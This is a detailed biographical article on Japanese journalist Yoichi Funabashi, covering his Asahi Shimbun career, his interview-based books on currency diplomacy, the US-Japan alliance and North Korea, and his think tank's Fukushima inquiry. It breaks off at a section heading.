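# Yoichi Funabashi: Asahi Shimbun correspondent, editor-in-chief and think-tank founder

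## From reporter to editor-in-chief at the Asahi Shimbun, 1968 to 2010

Yoichi Funabashi (船橋洋一, born in Beijing in 1944) is a Japanese journalist and author who writes mainly about diplomacy, Japan's alliance with the United States, and how governments behave in a crisis. He joined the Asahi Shimbun, one of Japan's largest newspapers, in 1968 and stayed until December 2010, serving as editor-in-chief for the last three and a half years. While at the newspaper, he also wrote books about policy decisions and sat on government panels. In September 2011, six months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, he founded the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation (RJIF), a think tank in Tokyo. He now chairs the Global Council of the International House of Japan, a Tokyo institution for international exchange.

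### The Asahi Shimbun

The Asahi began in Osaka in 1879 and is now a national daily, second in circulation to the Yomiuri Shimbun. *The Asahi Shimbun's Foiled Foray into Watchdog Journalism* (Fackler, 2016) called it the "quality paper" that intellectuals favour. A third paper, the Mainichi Shimbun, was once their equal. The Keio University media scholar Oishi (大石, 2015) traces the Mainichi's decline mainly to 1972, when prosecutors indicted one of its reporters over leaked government secrets and the paper apologised for the reporter's methods and for failing to protect the source. Its sales fell far behind over the next two decades. The three leading papers of the time when Funabashi joined the Asahi had therefore become two by the middle of his career. The Asahi sold nearly 8 million copies of its morning edition in 2010 and about 3.3 million in the first half of 2025.

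The Asahi leans left. Kasahara's study of how newspapers frame issues, *メディア・フレーム構築過程の分析* (笠原, 2015), notes that scholars and journalists alike put the Asahi and the Mainichi at one pole of the national press and the Yomiuri and the Sankei Shimbun at the other. People came to see the Asahi and the Yomiuri as direct rivals in the 1990s, when they differed most clearly over the constitution. The Yomiuri published a draft of a revised constitution in 1994, and the Asahi published its own proposal, "International Cooperation and the Constitution", the next year. The Asahi has long defended Article 9, which renounces war. Its management has lately wanted a more neutral tone. The company's president said in an interview with the business publisher Toyo Keizai that media that keep repeating strong claims do not win people's affection (茶山, 2025).

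### Education and postings

Funabashi graduated from the University of Tokyo's College of Arts and Sciences in 1968 and joined the Asahi the same year. The outline of his later career is well established, and a short profile by Newsweek Japan in *船橋洋一が語る7つの国家的危機と克服法* (2026) matches the English-language biographies on every main posting. His early years are less well documented. *Former editor-in-chief of the "Asahi Shimbun" to receive 2015 Shorenstein Journalism Award*, an announcement by Shorenstein APARC, Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre, describes his career as beginning in Beijing in 1980, which omits his first twelve years at the paper. The only dated event from those years is a Nieman Fellowship, a year of study at Harvard for working journalists, in 1975–76.

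Funabashi was a correspondent in Beijing from 1980 to 1981, in the first years of Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms, and in Washington from 1984 to 1987, when trade disputes dominated relations between Japan and the United States. He spent part of 1987 as a visiting fellow at the Institute for International Economics in Washington and published a book on the management of the dollar in 1988. Keio University awarded him a doctorate in 1992. From 1993 to 1997 he ran the paper's American coverage from Washington as US General Bureau Chief.

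Funabashi then spent ten years as a columnist and chief diplomatic correspondent. During this period he also held university posts, including a fellowship at Columbia in 2003 and a visiting professorship at the University of Tokyo in 2005–06. He moved between the newsroom and research institutes unusually often for a newspaper reporter, which helps to explain why his work is so much about policy and so little about subjects such as crime or elections.

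### The columns

Funabashi won prizes for his journalism on international affairs, particularly Japan's foreign policy. His columns in the Asahi reached millions of Japanese readers, while his articles in the American journals *Foreign Affairs* and *Foreign Policy* reached officials and academics abroad. He was also a contributing editor of *Foreign Policy*.

After his newspaper years, Funabashi wrote a one-page essay, *地政学的知性を研ぎ澄ませ* ("Sharpen your geopolitical intelligence"), that gives an idea of how he argues at column length. It opened an issue of *Gaiko*, a diplomatic magazine that Japan's foreign ministry carries on its website. Funabashi claims that Japan spent most of the postwar period without directly feeling geopolitical risk, by which he means the pressure that geography and history put on a country's strategy. He argues that to stop an enemy one step short of its mainland, Japan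 needs the Korean peninsula and Taiwan to stay out of hostile hands, but that this need can become the greatest source of tension with Korea and China. He then discusses oil and gas routes through the straits of Hormuz and Malacca, and population, arguing that a country where nearly 40 per cent of people are elderly will not stay rich for long.

Funabashi then turns against the essay's own theme and warns readers not to become addicted to geopolitics, because Japan tried before the war to fence off Asia as its own sphere and failed. He thinks the long-term strategy has to rest on the rule of law and an open international order. The essay is compact and the turn is well judged, but Funabashi gives no examples to support his claims that China excels at geopolitical thinking and that a large gap separates it from Japan in this respect.

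In a keynote speech at Stanford in May 2016, Funabashi said China had historically been the "most divisive element" between Tokyo and Washington, according to Shorenstein APARC's *China poses "most strategic challenge" for US-Japan relationship, Funabashi says*. He attributed this to how the allies saw each other. Americans thought Japan was too intent on balancing against China, while the Japanese thought the Obama administration was too intent on engaging it. He rejected the idea that a new Cold War had begun. He argued that Japan could reduce the danger of China and Russia combining against it by dealing with both, provided that it reassured Washington about what it was doing.

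Funabashi also said that the American election that year "may not be political business as usual" and could do long-term harm to relations with Asia. His test case was the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries that no candidate still in the race supported. Michael Armacost, a former US ambassador to Japan who was also on the panel, agreed and put the chance of ratification before the election "somewhere between negligible and nil". The United States left the agreement the following January. Funabashi's warning was sound on trade, at least, though Armacost's agreement suggests that well-informed people already shared it.

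### Editor-in-chief, June 2007 to December 2010

The Asahi appointed Funabashi editor-in-chief on 26 June 2007. The Japanese title is *shuhitsu* (主筆), roughly "chief pen", and in Japanese newspapers it traditionally belongs to the senior writer who answers for the paper's opinions. The role differs from what an American reader would expect, because a managing editor ordinarily runs a Japanese newsroom, assigning reporters and deciding what goes on the front page. A chief editorial writer (*ronsetsu shukan*, 論説主幹) ordinarily leads the team that drafts the unsigned editorials. Toyo Keizai's prize announcement *第36回「石橋湛山賞」受賞作決定* (2015) lists both chief editorial writer and editor-in-chief in the career of Yoshibumi Wakamiya, another Asahi political journalist, which shows that the two posts were distinct at the Asahi.

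It is unclear how far Funabashi could overrule the people in those two jobs. The biographies from Stanford and Newsweek Japan give his title and dates but not his powers. Asia Society's *Yoichi Funabashi*, a biography attached to a December 2008 interview, describes him as both editor-in-chief and columnist. Daily charge of a newsroom that produced two editions a day would have left little time for a column, so the post probably involved more writing and setting direction than management.

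By the usual count, Funabashi was only the third editor-in-chief in the company's 128-year history, so the Asahi must have gone without one for long stretches. An earlier holder of the post, Taketora Ogata, had great power during the war, until the company's president removed him in December 1943 to secure control for himself. English-language reports also use the title for other jobs. The Japan Times' *Asahi Shimbun chief dies of pneumonia* (1999) reports that the company's late president, Muneyuki Matsushita, was "editor in chief" for a time before 1996. If the usual count is right, that was a translation of some other senior post.

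Funabashi took over at a tense time for the paper. In May 2007 it received two postcards threatening to kill its staff, according to The Japan Times Weekly's *Asahi Shimbun receives death threats* (2007). The sender alluded to a 1987 attack in which a gunman killed one Asahi journalist and wounded another at a bureau in Hyogo Prefecture. The report said the paper was known for criticising government leaders' visits to Yasukuni, the Tokyo shrine that honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals.

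The first big foreign-policy argument of Funabashi's editorship was over Japan's refuelling mission in the Indian Ocean. Japanese naval ships had been refuelling vessels of the American-led coalition there since 2001, under a special anti-terrorism law that expired on 1 November 2007. In an editorial that day, the Asahi called for Japan to withdraw from Iraq and rethink both the refuelling and the war on terror, and in a subheading it described the end of the refuelling as unavoidable. The newspaper accepted that the international community had supported the attack on the Taliban for sheltering Osama bin Laden, and that Japan's refuelling had been part of that effort. But it argued that security in Afghanistan was getting worse after six years, and that Japan should not continue a policy of doubtful legitimacy at home merely out of regard for other countries.

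The political commentator Masaaki Sugiura (杉浦, 2007), in *わが目を疑う朝日の社説* ("An Asahi editorial that made me doubt my eyes"), attacked the piece the same morning. He argued that the word "end" was plainly wrong, because the law had lapsed but parliament had yet to decide whether the mission would end; the Asahi's own news report referred to a suspension. He also cited opinion polls in which about half the public favoured resuming the refuelling; only the Asahi's poll differed. He accused the paper of inconsistency, because it had opposed prime ministers' visits to Yasukuni chiefly out of regard for other countries and now treated such regard as a poor reason for policy.

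Sugiura was right about the word, but the other two points are weaker. Support from half the public is compatible with doubtful legitimacy, and the editorial writers had objected to a policy based *only* on foreign opinion, so they could still count it as one reason among others. Sugiura directed all these criticisms at the editorial writers. Readers can fairly hold an editor-in-chief responsible for a paper's general line, but an unsigned editorial is poor evidence of what Funabashi himself thought about refuelling.

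### Prizes

Funabashi's first major award was the Vaughn-Ueda Prize, for reporting on international affairs. The World Economic Forum's *Yoichi Funabashi* dates it to 1984. Asia Society and the programme for the Stanford ceremony, Shorenstein APARC's *Shorenstein Journalism Award Panel Discussion* (2016), both give 1985. The earlier date could be the year of the reporting and the later one the year of the presentation.

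Funabashi won the Ishibashi Tanzan Prize in 1992 for his articles in *Foreign Affairs* and *Foreign Policy*. A foundation named after Tanzan Ishibashi, a journalist who became prime minister in the 1950s, runs the prize with sponsorship from Toyo Keizai. In 2015 experts around the country nominated more than forty books and essays, and a jury chose Wakamiya's study of how Japanese conservatives have viewed Asia. If the procedure was similar in 1992, the award reflects Japanese specialists' opinion of work that Funabashi had published for foreign readers.

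In 1994 Funabashi won the Japan Press Award for columns on international affairs. The World Economic Forum calls it the Japan Press Club Award and describes the subject as Japan's foreign policy. Stanford and Asia Society both say the award is known as Japan's "Pulitzer Prize". Their wording is so similar that it almost certainly comes from one supplied biography, so they should count as a single source for the comparison.

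Of Funabashi's awards, the 2015 Shorenstein Journalism Award has the most detailed published reasons. Stanford set up the $10,000 award in 2002 for American journalists who had helped their readers understand Asia, and opened it to Asian journalists in 2011. Earlier winners include Barbara Demick, who wrote about life in North Korea, and Aung Zaw, who founded the Burmese publication *The Irrawaddy*. RJIF (2016) announced in February 2016 that Funabashi was the first Japanese recipient, and he accepted the award at Stanford on 6 May.

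Two jurors explained the choice. Nayan Chanda, a former editor of the *Far Eastern Economic Review*, praised Funabashi's knowledge of both sides of the Pacific and called him "a valuable interpreter and interlocutor in both countries". Orville Schell, a director at the Asia Society in New York, said that Funabashi was in many ways "the heart and soul" of the Asahi, but put even more weight on his ease in other languages and cultures. Asia Society's 2008 biography of Funabashi lists him as one of its international trustees, so Schell was in part praising a colleague. Both jurors admired Funabashi's role in explaining Japan to Americans and Americans to Japan, and neither singled out a particular story.

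That role has a drawback, as Chanda's word "interlocutor" suggests, because a journalist who explains what officials think depends on their willingness to talk. Fackler writes that Japan's big national media favour cosy ties with officials through press clubs, the reporters' groups attached to ministries and other institutions, and that investigative reporting is relatively rare as a result. The Asahi created a desk of thirty journalists for such work only after the Fukushima accident, when Funabashi had already left. Fackler is criticising the national press as a whole, but Funabashi was closer to government than most journalists. By 2008, while still on the Asahi's staff, he had served on a prime minister's commission on Japan's goals and on a government commission for reform of the foreign ministry, the institution at the centre of his beat. These memberships gave readers reason to ask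 whether his columns were soft on the ministry, though they do not prove that any of them was.

In a statement on the Shorenstein award, Funabashi said that he had covered the region for more than forty years without a major military conflict and had never needed to become a war correspondent. This slightly overstates the region's peace, since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. He said that his main concern now was to do what he could as a journalist to keep the region peaceful. In a later comment for the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Reflections on Journalism Across Asia*, he said more explicitly that journalists should do more than react to crises, and should actively look for ways "to prevent and defuse" them. Though he did not make this argument himself, a seat on a government commission is a natural extension of the job on that view, while a reporter who thinks that the press exists to check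 the government would call it a conflict of interest.

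## Books reconstructed from interviews with policymakers

Funabashi's main sources for his books were officials he had come to know as a correspondent. Three of the best known books date from his Asahi years: *Managing the Dollar*, on currency policy in the 1980s; *Alliance Adrift*, on Japan's alliance with the United States in the 1990s; and *The Peninsula Question*, on North Korea's nuclear weapons. All three are policy histories in which he reconstructed a series of government decisions mainly by interviewing the people who took part in them.

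### How Funabashi worked

Funabashi interviewed more than 200 officials, scholars and others for *Alliance Adrift*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' press release for the book, *U.S.-Japan Alliance Must Be Redefined, Says Funabashi*. For *The Peninsula Question* (2007), he interviewed more than 160 diplomats and decision-makers from five countries, according to its publisher, the Brookings Institution. James Kelly, the American official who led the mission at the start of the crisis the book covers, counted seven countries in his review, *A Chronicle of the Second Korean Nuclear Crisis* (The American Interest, 2008). He also noted many anonymous sources, including several North Koreans.

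Reviewers compare Funabashi with Bob Woodward, the Washington Post reporter who narrates meetings scene by scene from insiders' memories. The publisher of *Alliance Adrift* made the same comparison on the book's jacket. The Japan Times' *Testing times for Japan-U.S. alliance* (2000) repeated it as a warning to readers, but noted that Funabashi, unlike Woodward, footnotes almost every quotation. He even gives both people's thoughts in some private conversations. The references in *The Peninsula Question* run from page 483 to page 559. Footnotes to interviews are still weaker than footnotes to documents, because readers learn where a statement came from but cannot check it.

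Funabashi also used documents. *Managing the Dollar* reprints the main international statements of the period. The World and Japan Database, a university collection of diplomatic texts, cites the book as its source for the Plaza announcement (*Announcement of the Ministers of Finance and Central Bank Governors*, 1985).

Books based on interviews tend to favour officials who talk, because they can explain their motives at length, while people who refuse to be interviewed appear mainly as colleagues and rivals remember them. People also tend to remember their own part in a meeting too favourably. These biases matter more in some episodes than in others, and *Managing the Dollar* is the best book to check for them because governments have since released some of their own records.

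### *Managing the Dollar* (1988)

In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, kept interest rates high to bring down inflation, while President Reagan cut taxes and borrowed heavily. Foreign investors moved money into the country to earn the higher returns. Between July 1980 and March 1985 the dollar rose by nearly 55 per cent against the other main currencies, according to Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz's *U.S. Foreign-Exchange-Market Intervention during the Volcker-Greenspan Era, 1981–1997* (2015). American manufacturers lost business to imports and pressed Congress for protection. Reagan's first Treasury secretary, Donald Regan, saw the strong dollar as a sign of confidence and rarely agreed to intervene (to buy or sell currencies to move the exchange rate). James Baker, who replaced him in February 1985, had no objection in principle to intervening.

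On 22 September 1985 Baker met the other G5 finance ministers, from Japan, West Germany, France and Britain, and the five countries' central bank governors at the Plaza Hotel in New York. In their announcement, the Plaza Accord, they called "some further orderly appreciation" of the other currencies desirable and promised to cooperate more closely to encourage it. The announcement did not contain the word "intervention".

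Funabashi found out what the ministers had in mind. David Mulford, a US Treasury official, had drafted a "nonpaper", a document without official status, for a preparatory meeting in London a week earlier. It aimed for the dollar to fall by 10 to 12 per cent over the near term and provided for up to $18 billion of intervention over six weeks, divided among the five countries. The governments never released the nonpaper. In *The Plaza Accord 30 Years Later*, the Harvard economist Frankel relies on Funabashi for most of these details and adds, citing American government sources, that the ministers accepted the 10 to 12 per cent figure at the Plaza.

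Bordo and colleagues convert that aim into about 214 to 218 yen and 2.54 to 2.59 marks to the dollar. When the operation ended on 8 November, the dollar stood at 205.6 yen and 2.62 marks, so it had fallen more than planned against the yen and not quite enough against the mark. The five countries spent less than half of the money. According to Frankel's figures, the United States had spent $3.2 billion by the end of October and the other four a combined $5 billion.

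Japan was more willing than West Germany to see its currency rise. Within days of the Plaza meeting, the Los Angeles Times' *Dollar Stages Broad Retreat in Late Trading* mentioned a forthcoming Japanese newspaper report that the Bank of Japan wanted a rate of 200 to 210 yen to the dollar, a stronger yen than the nonpaper's target. Funabashi devotes a chapter to Japan's leading part in shaping the accord and argues that the Japanese authorities saw a chance to play a role that matched their country's economic strength.

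Funabashi reports both the American complaint that the Germans were not doing enough and the German response. West Germany belonged to the European Monetary System, which held several European currencies close together. If it alone sold large amounts of dollars for marks, the mark might rise against the other currencies in the system, so the Germans wanted other Europeans to sell more. Trading figures allow a rough check on the American complaint. From 23 September to 8 November, the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, sold about $1.2 billion, while the United States sold nearly $1.9 billion for marks. Bordo and colleagues call these amounts nearly equal, which understates the gap. Both the complaint and the German excuse had some basis, so Funabashi informed readers better by reporting both than he would have by reporting only one.

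Interviews with participants in the Plaza Accord are good evidence of what they intended, but cannot show whether it worked, because on that question the participants know little more than anyone else who watched the market. The dollar had peaked in February 1985 and had already lost 13 per cent by the time of the meeting. It dropped another 4 per cent on the Monday after the announcement, then kept falling at about its earlier pace. Martin Feldstein, formerly Reagan's chief economic adviser, concluded that the policy had changed little. Bordo and colleagues likewise find that the announcement had a brief effect, and attribute the rest of the fall mainly to interest rates. Frankel replies that traders had begun selling dollars early in the year partly because they expected Baker to be friendlier to intervention. His research with Kathryn Dominguez found that in 10 of 11 major episodes of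 intervention between 1985 and 1991, the mark-dollar exchange rate moved the way governments wanted over the following month.

The question became practical again at the end of July 2026, when the United States and Japan bought yen together, for the first time in about 28 years according to Jiji Press' *Dollar Dips below 155.50 Yen after Japan-U.S. Action* (2026).

### The secret ranges of the Louvre Accord

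The dollar fell from 260 yen in February 1985 to 155 in September 1986, according to the Japan Economic Foundation. Japanese exporters were suffering, and both Japan and West Germany wanted the slide to stop. Baker used the threat of a still weaker dollar to press both countries to stimulate their economies.

*Managing the Dollar* describes this bargaining in detail. In the summer of 1986 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, urged Karl Otto Pöhl, the president of the Bundesbank, to cut German interest rates. Pöhl said he would consider it only if Baker publicly said he was ready to stabilise the dollar. Volcker promised to raise the idea with Baker, who turned it down.

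The two sides reached the Louvre Accord in Paris on 22 February 1987. The United States promised to help steady the dollar, Japan to lower its discount rate and prepare a supplementary budget, and West Germany to enlarge its planned tax cuts. Canada joined the G5 countries in the agreement, but Italy stayed away. The published text referred only to keeping exchange rates stable "around current levels".

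Funabashi reported that the ministers had privately put numbers on those words. He wrote that Jacques de Larosière, the governor of the Bank of France, and Richard Darman, Baker's deputy, finalized a proposal in the last hour of dinner the day before. It set a midpoint for each currency and two limits on either side. Once a rate had moved 2.5 per cent from its midpoint, countries could voluntarily begin to intervene together. They would intensify their efforts as it moved further, and at 5 per cent they had to consult about changing their policies. The arrangement was provisional until April, when the ministers moved the midpoint for the yen.

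| Units per dollar | Midpoint | 2.5 per cent limits | 5 per cent limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks, February 1987 | 1.8250 | 1.78 to 1.87 | 1.74 to 1.92 |
| Yen, February 1987 | 153.50 | 149.8 to 157.3 | 146.2 to 161.2 |
| Yen, April 1987 | 146 | 142.4 to 149.7 | 139.0 to 153.3 |

This was a bold claim to base on interviews. Baker had said in March 1987 that the ministers had set no target zones, and Bordo and colleagues found no statement of the targets in the Federal Reserve's published documents. They also thought Funabashi was unclear about how seriously the delegates took any such figures. As some support for his account, they cite a 1992 book by Volcker and Toyoo Gyohten, a senior Japanese finance official. Both men were in Paris, and they wrote that the US Treasury had been discussing target ranges for some time before the meeting.

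Better evidence comes from a British Treasury file, the Margaret Thatcher Archive's *Group of Five Seven and Ten Meetings Washington September 1987* (1987). Geoffrey Littler, a Treasury official, wrote a secret note on a G5 meeting held in Washington on 8 April. He recorded that the ministers had agreed to replace the midpoint of 153.50 yen to the dollar with 146, and to keep the margins for intervention in the same proportions as in Paris. Both midpoints match Funabashi's exactly, and the note confirms that there were margins, though not their size. Littler's account differs slightly from that of Bordo and colleagues, who cite Funabashi, date the change to 6 April and attribute it to the six countries of the Louvre Accord.

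Ministers' public remarks at the time, preserved in wire reports in a text collection on the software site MetaCPAN, also fit the limits. *G-6 Wants to Hold Dlr Above 150 Yen* reports that in March Japan's prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, told parliament that the six countries had committed themselves to keeping the dollar above 150 yen, almost exactly the lower 2.5 per cent limit. In April, with the dollar near 146 yen, the finance minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, said that the yen's rise was "not outside the range we agreed to", according to *Miyazawa Says Yen Still Inside Paris Range*. That was just about true of a 5 per cent band but not of a 2.5 per cent one. Neither remark is proof, since 150 is a round number and Miyazawa wanted to calm the market. Another report in the collection refers to the "secret ranges" of the Paris agreement, so financial journalists already knew that ranges existed.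 Funabashi added the figures and the story of how ministers arrived at them.

Littler's papers also show why a historian of this episode needed interviews and could not rely on public statements. The Italians were furious at rumours that the G5 had met without them on 21 February. The G5 ministers, who were holding such a meeting at the time, agreed to tell anyone who asked that there had been only informal consultations and a private dinner.

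The British notes support those who doubted that the commitment was serious. The Louvre ranges existed, but the governments had not settled how to defend them. Littler described an "appalling discussion" over lunch in April about who should pay for intervention. Baker offered to raise the American limit from $4 billion to $5 billion if Japan and Europe would match it. Pöhl feared that the Americans would spend everything on the yen and have nothing left when the mark came under strain. They reached no agreement, and the British chancellor, Nigel Lawson, suggested that, since they plainly all agreed, they could end the meeting.

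According to the finance scholar Cosset (1990), in *Funabashi, Yoichi. Managing the Dollar*, Funabashi concluded that the Louvre Accord failed because the G5 did not act on monetary and fiscal policy. The American government did not reduce its deficit substantially, and the German tax cuts did little for growth. This inaction reflected a dispute between finance ministers, who wanted central banks to coordinate interest rates, and central bankers, who defended their independence and thought fiscal policy should do more. Even when the governments reached a deal, none of them could compel the others to carry it out. Cosset recommended the book to students of the international monetary system for its precise account of how monetary diplomacy works, though he mistakenly placed the Plaza Hotel in France.

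### *Asia-Pacific Fusion* (1995) and *Alliance Adrift* (1998)

Funabashi's next English-language book, *Asia-Pacific Fusion*, examined Japan's part in Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of governments around the Pacific. It won the Mainichi Shimbun's Asia Pacific Grand Prix.

*Alliance Adrift* returned to relations between Tokyo and Washington. Funabashi was running the Asahi's American coverage from Washington during most of the events he describes. The International House of Japan dates the book to 1998, but the publisher's page says it was released in October 1999. In 1996 he received an Abe Fellowship for a project on achieving cooperation between the United States, Japan and China, according to the Social Science Research Council.

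Japan and the United States formed their alliance in 1951 against the Soviet Union. Funabashi follows their search for a new purpose after the Soviet collapse through four cases. The first is their long quarrel over trade. The second is the suspicion that North Korea was building nuclear weapons, which raised the question of what Japan would do in a Korean war. The third is the tension between China and the United States over Taiwan, during which China carried out missile tests. The fourth began in 1995, when American servicemen raped a schoolgirl on Okinawa, the southern island where the United States keeps many of its bases in Japan. The crime set off large protests against the alliance.

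Funabashi concluded that too few people were running the alliance. He called for it to move beyond a "secretarial" relationship, apparently meaning one that officials manage among themselves, and to involve Congress, the Japanese parliament and the public. He also thought the United States should explain its strategy to a new generation of Japanese and stop taking their consent for granted. His method is a little at odds with this conclusion, because interviews with officials are much better suited to showing how a small circle handled the Okinawa protests than to explaining why so many Okinawans joined them.

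The Japan Times reviewer called Funabashi's access extraordinary and thought he had interviewed nearly every major player on both sides of the Pacific. The book's details include Prime Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto's preferred drinks and the rates the Hotel Okura charged the government. But the reviewer found the translation clumsy in places and the order of events hard to follow, and judged that half of the book's 501 pages could be cut with little harm. Historians may value some of the material that ordinary readers would skip. The book won the Shincho Arts and Sciences Award in Japan.

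### *The Peninsula Question* (2007)

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea had frozen its production of plutonium, a bomb material, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two nuclear power reactors. In the summer of 2002 American intelligence concluded that North Korea was secretly pursuing a different bomb material, enriched uranium. Kelly flew to Pyongyang that October to confront the North Koreans. The fuel shipments stopped by the end of the year, and North Korea then expelled international inspectors and resumed making plutonium. From 2003 China hosted the Six-Party Talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. Funabashi's account ends with North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006.

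Divisions inside each government recur throughout the book. Observing Japan's *Recommended Book* (2008) found them sharpest in Washington and Tokyo, and concluded from Funabashi's interviews that domestic politics limited negotiators as much as relations between states did. Most of the main characters were not heads of government and had little room to act. Junichiro Koizumi, the prime minister who went to Pyongyang in 2002 and again in 2004 to seek normal relations, was perhaps the only one both able and willing to make a breakthrough. The reviewer called the book unmatched as a chronicle, but said it gave few answers to the question in its title.

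Funabashi's most striking claim is that for several months in late 2002 and early 2003 President Jiang Zemin believed the United States might attack North Korea, and that this fear drove the unusually active Chinese diplomacy that led to the talks. At the time, interviews were almost the only way to learn this. But the account makes China look good, as the country that prevented a war, so it would be more credible if someone with no stake in it confirmed it.

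The publisher quotes praise for *The Peninsula Question* from Andrew Nathan of *Foreign Affairs*, who concluded from the book that North Korea was skilled at dividing its enemies and would probably never give up its weapons. Makoto Iokibe, president of Japan's National Defense Academy, called the book an indispensable source for future historians. The publisher also quotes praise from the Asahi Shimbun, whose editor-in-chief was Funabashi.

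Kelly's review is more useful than any of these because he attended some of the meetings Funabashi describes. He thought some of the quotations "more likely approximate than literal", but found their likeness to the real conversations uncanny. He judged the account of his own meetings in Pyongyang mostly accurate, and learned new details about discussions inside his own government. Kelly was a fairly sympathetic reviewer, since he had often disagreed with the American hawks Funabashi criticises. Even so, few histories of secret talks are checked by a leading participant within a year.

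Kelly also found gaps. Funabashi does not mention that the fuel shipments ended partly because American law required the administration to certify that North Korea was keeping its side of the deal, which it could not honestly do. He also leaves out a meeting in Texas in May 2003 at which, in Kelly's view, President Bush and Koizumi settled their joint approach of "dialogue and pressure". The chapters go country by country, so readers have to work out for themselves how events in one capital affected another.

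One of Kelly's corrections shows the risk of relying on officials who are willing to talk. Funabashi passed on an account from Kim Young-sam, South Korea's president during an earlier nuclear crisis in 1994, of how close the United States had come to war and what Kim had done to prevent it. Kelly replied that the decision to attack had not been that near, and that most American participants remembered Kim's conduct as less heroic. Kim had strong reasons to tell the story as he did, and the Americans had some reason to play down the danger.

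Kelly's main complaint was that Funabashi describes better than he analyses. Near the end of the book, Funabashi lists each country's "lost opportunities" without weighing them against one another. One is Kelly's own visit, when Funabashi suggests Washington could have dropped Kelly's talking points on uranium and drawn the North Koreans into wider negotiations that would have covered it. Kelly thought this unlikely because the uranium programme was too important to leave aside. He was defending his own mission, but his doubt was fair given the evidence. Whether a softer approach would have worked depends on what Kim Jong-il would have accepted, and Funabashi's few unnamed North Korean sources could not tell him that.

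## The think tank and its inquiries into Fukushima and COVID-19

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Funabashi had left the Asahi three months earlier. He believed that neither Japan's governments nor its parliament had ever investigated such events properly or told the public the truth about them. That September he founded RJIF and made investigating the accident its first project. He had written his earlier books alone, but for this project he directed a team, which published its findings in the name of a panel of experts.

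### The Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation

Funabashi wanted RJIF to influence public debate about Japan's debt and economic stagnation as well as the accident. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), an article in the Asia-Pacific Journal that compares the four main Japanese inquiries, describes his partners only as a group of "progressive-minded Japanese". Shorenstein APARC calls him a co-founder without naming the others, while Asia Pacific Initiative's *About API* names him as the sole founder.

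His model, according to the notes to *Lessons From Fukushima*, was the American investigations into the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Those inquiries were official, but RJIF, as a private body, could run only an independent one, with no legal power to compel witnesses or documents.

RJIF refused donations from anyone directly connected with the accident. Funabashi also decided against working with a university, because the electricity industry gave universities money and had considerable influence over them. These were sensible precautions, but by 2013 RJIF had released no specific information about its donors, so outsiders could not verify that it was following its rule on donations.

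### The Fukushima inquiry, 2011–12

Funabashi and his colleagues chose seven commission members in the summer of 2011, before RJIF formally existed. They included a former prosecutor-general and a former chairman of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board of governors. The first chairman, the medical professor Kiyoshi Kurokawa, soon left to lead parliament's inquiry. Koichi Kitazawa, a former head of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, replaced him. Funabashi was programme director. A working group of researchers, lawyers, journalists and other specialists drafted the report.

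The cabinet, parliament and Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which ran the plant, each set up an inquiry too.

| Inquiry | Chair | Interviews | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| RJIF | Koichi Kitazawa | More than 300 people | February 2012 |
| TEPCO | Masao Yamazaki, a company executive | About 600 employees | June 2012 |
| Cabinet | Yotaro Hatamura, an expert on accidents | Almost 800 interviews | July 2012 |
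| Parliament | Kiyoshi Kurokawa | Almost 1,200 people | July 2012 |

RJIF's commission was the first to question Naoto Kan, prime minister during the accident, according to the Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *The Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*. TEPCO's top executives refused to be interviewed or to hand over documents, so the team relied heavily on the cabinet inquiry's interim report for what had happened inside the reactors. Funabashi had promised in his founding statement (International House of Japan, *The Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*) to evaluate the government's interim analysis, but without the company's evidence the team had little means of checking the technical parts.

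The commission called the accident man-made and blamed TEPCO and the two nuclear regulators for failing to prepare for a complete loss of power. TEPCO said nobody could have foreseen such a large tsunami. The commission replied that the company's engineers had simulated a tsunami in 2006 that was larger than the plant's planners had assumed, and that senior officials had dismissed the work as "academic".

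The team traced this neglect to the 1950s, when the government began promoting nuclear power as a "dream energy". Officials and companies came to treat a severe accident in Japan as inconceivable, a belief the commission called the "safety myth". They avoided evacuation drills for fear that alarming residents would make it harder to find towns willing to host reactors. The two regulatory agencies had far less money and technical knowledge than the companies they supervised, and their responsibilities were not clearly divided. The Harvard Gazette's *Japan's mistakes* (2012) reported that Funabashi criticised the reluctance to alarm the public and the regulators' complacency when he presented the findings at Harvard in March 2012.

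The commission concluded that Prime Minister Kan's intervention at the plant during the emergency almost always had no effect or caused needless confusion. It also tried to explain why he and his advisers behaved as they did. The government's emergency manuals did not allow for several disasters at once, and nobody had explained them to Kan in practical terms before 15 March. He and his advisers were frightened, and they stopped trusting TEPCO and the regulators, who could not answer their questions. The commission praised the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, for continuing to pump seawater into a reactor after his head office told him to stop, but thought it a bad sign that the company's safety had depended on his disobedience.

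*Lessons From Fukushima* found that the inquiries agreed on most of the fundamental problems, with TEPCO's as a partial exception. This agreement supports RJIF's main conclusions, but less so its technical ones, because RJIF had borrowed from the cabinet's work on those. Parliament's commission concentrated on collusion between companies and regulators, while RJIF's added more on the history of nuclear policy and the state of mind in Kan's office. Interviews with politicians were a good way to learn about Kan's office. Parliament's commission also thought the earthquake might have damaged one reactor before the tsunami arrived. RJIF's considered this unlikely, but nobody could yet inspect the equipment.

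Funabashi had intended to publish an English version in the summer of 2012. At first, foreign readers had a three-page summary and an article he wrote with Kay Kitazawa for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The full findings, expanded and updated, did not come out in English until March 2014, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014). By then parliament's report had been available in English for well over a year, so RJIF had lost much of the advantage of finishing first.

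### Did TEPCO mean to abandon the plant?

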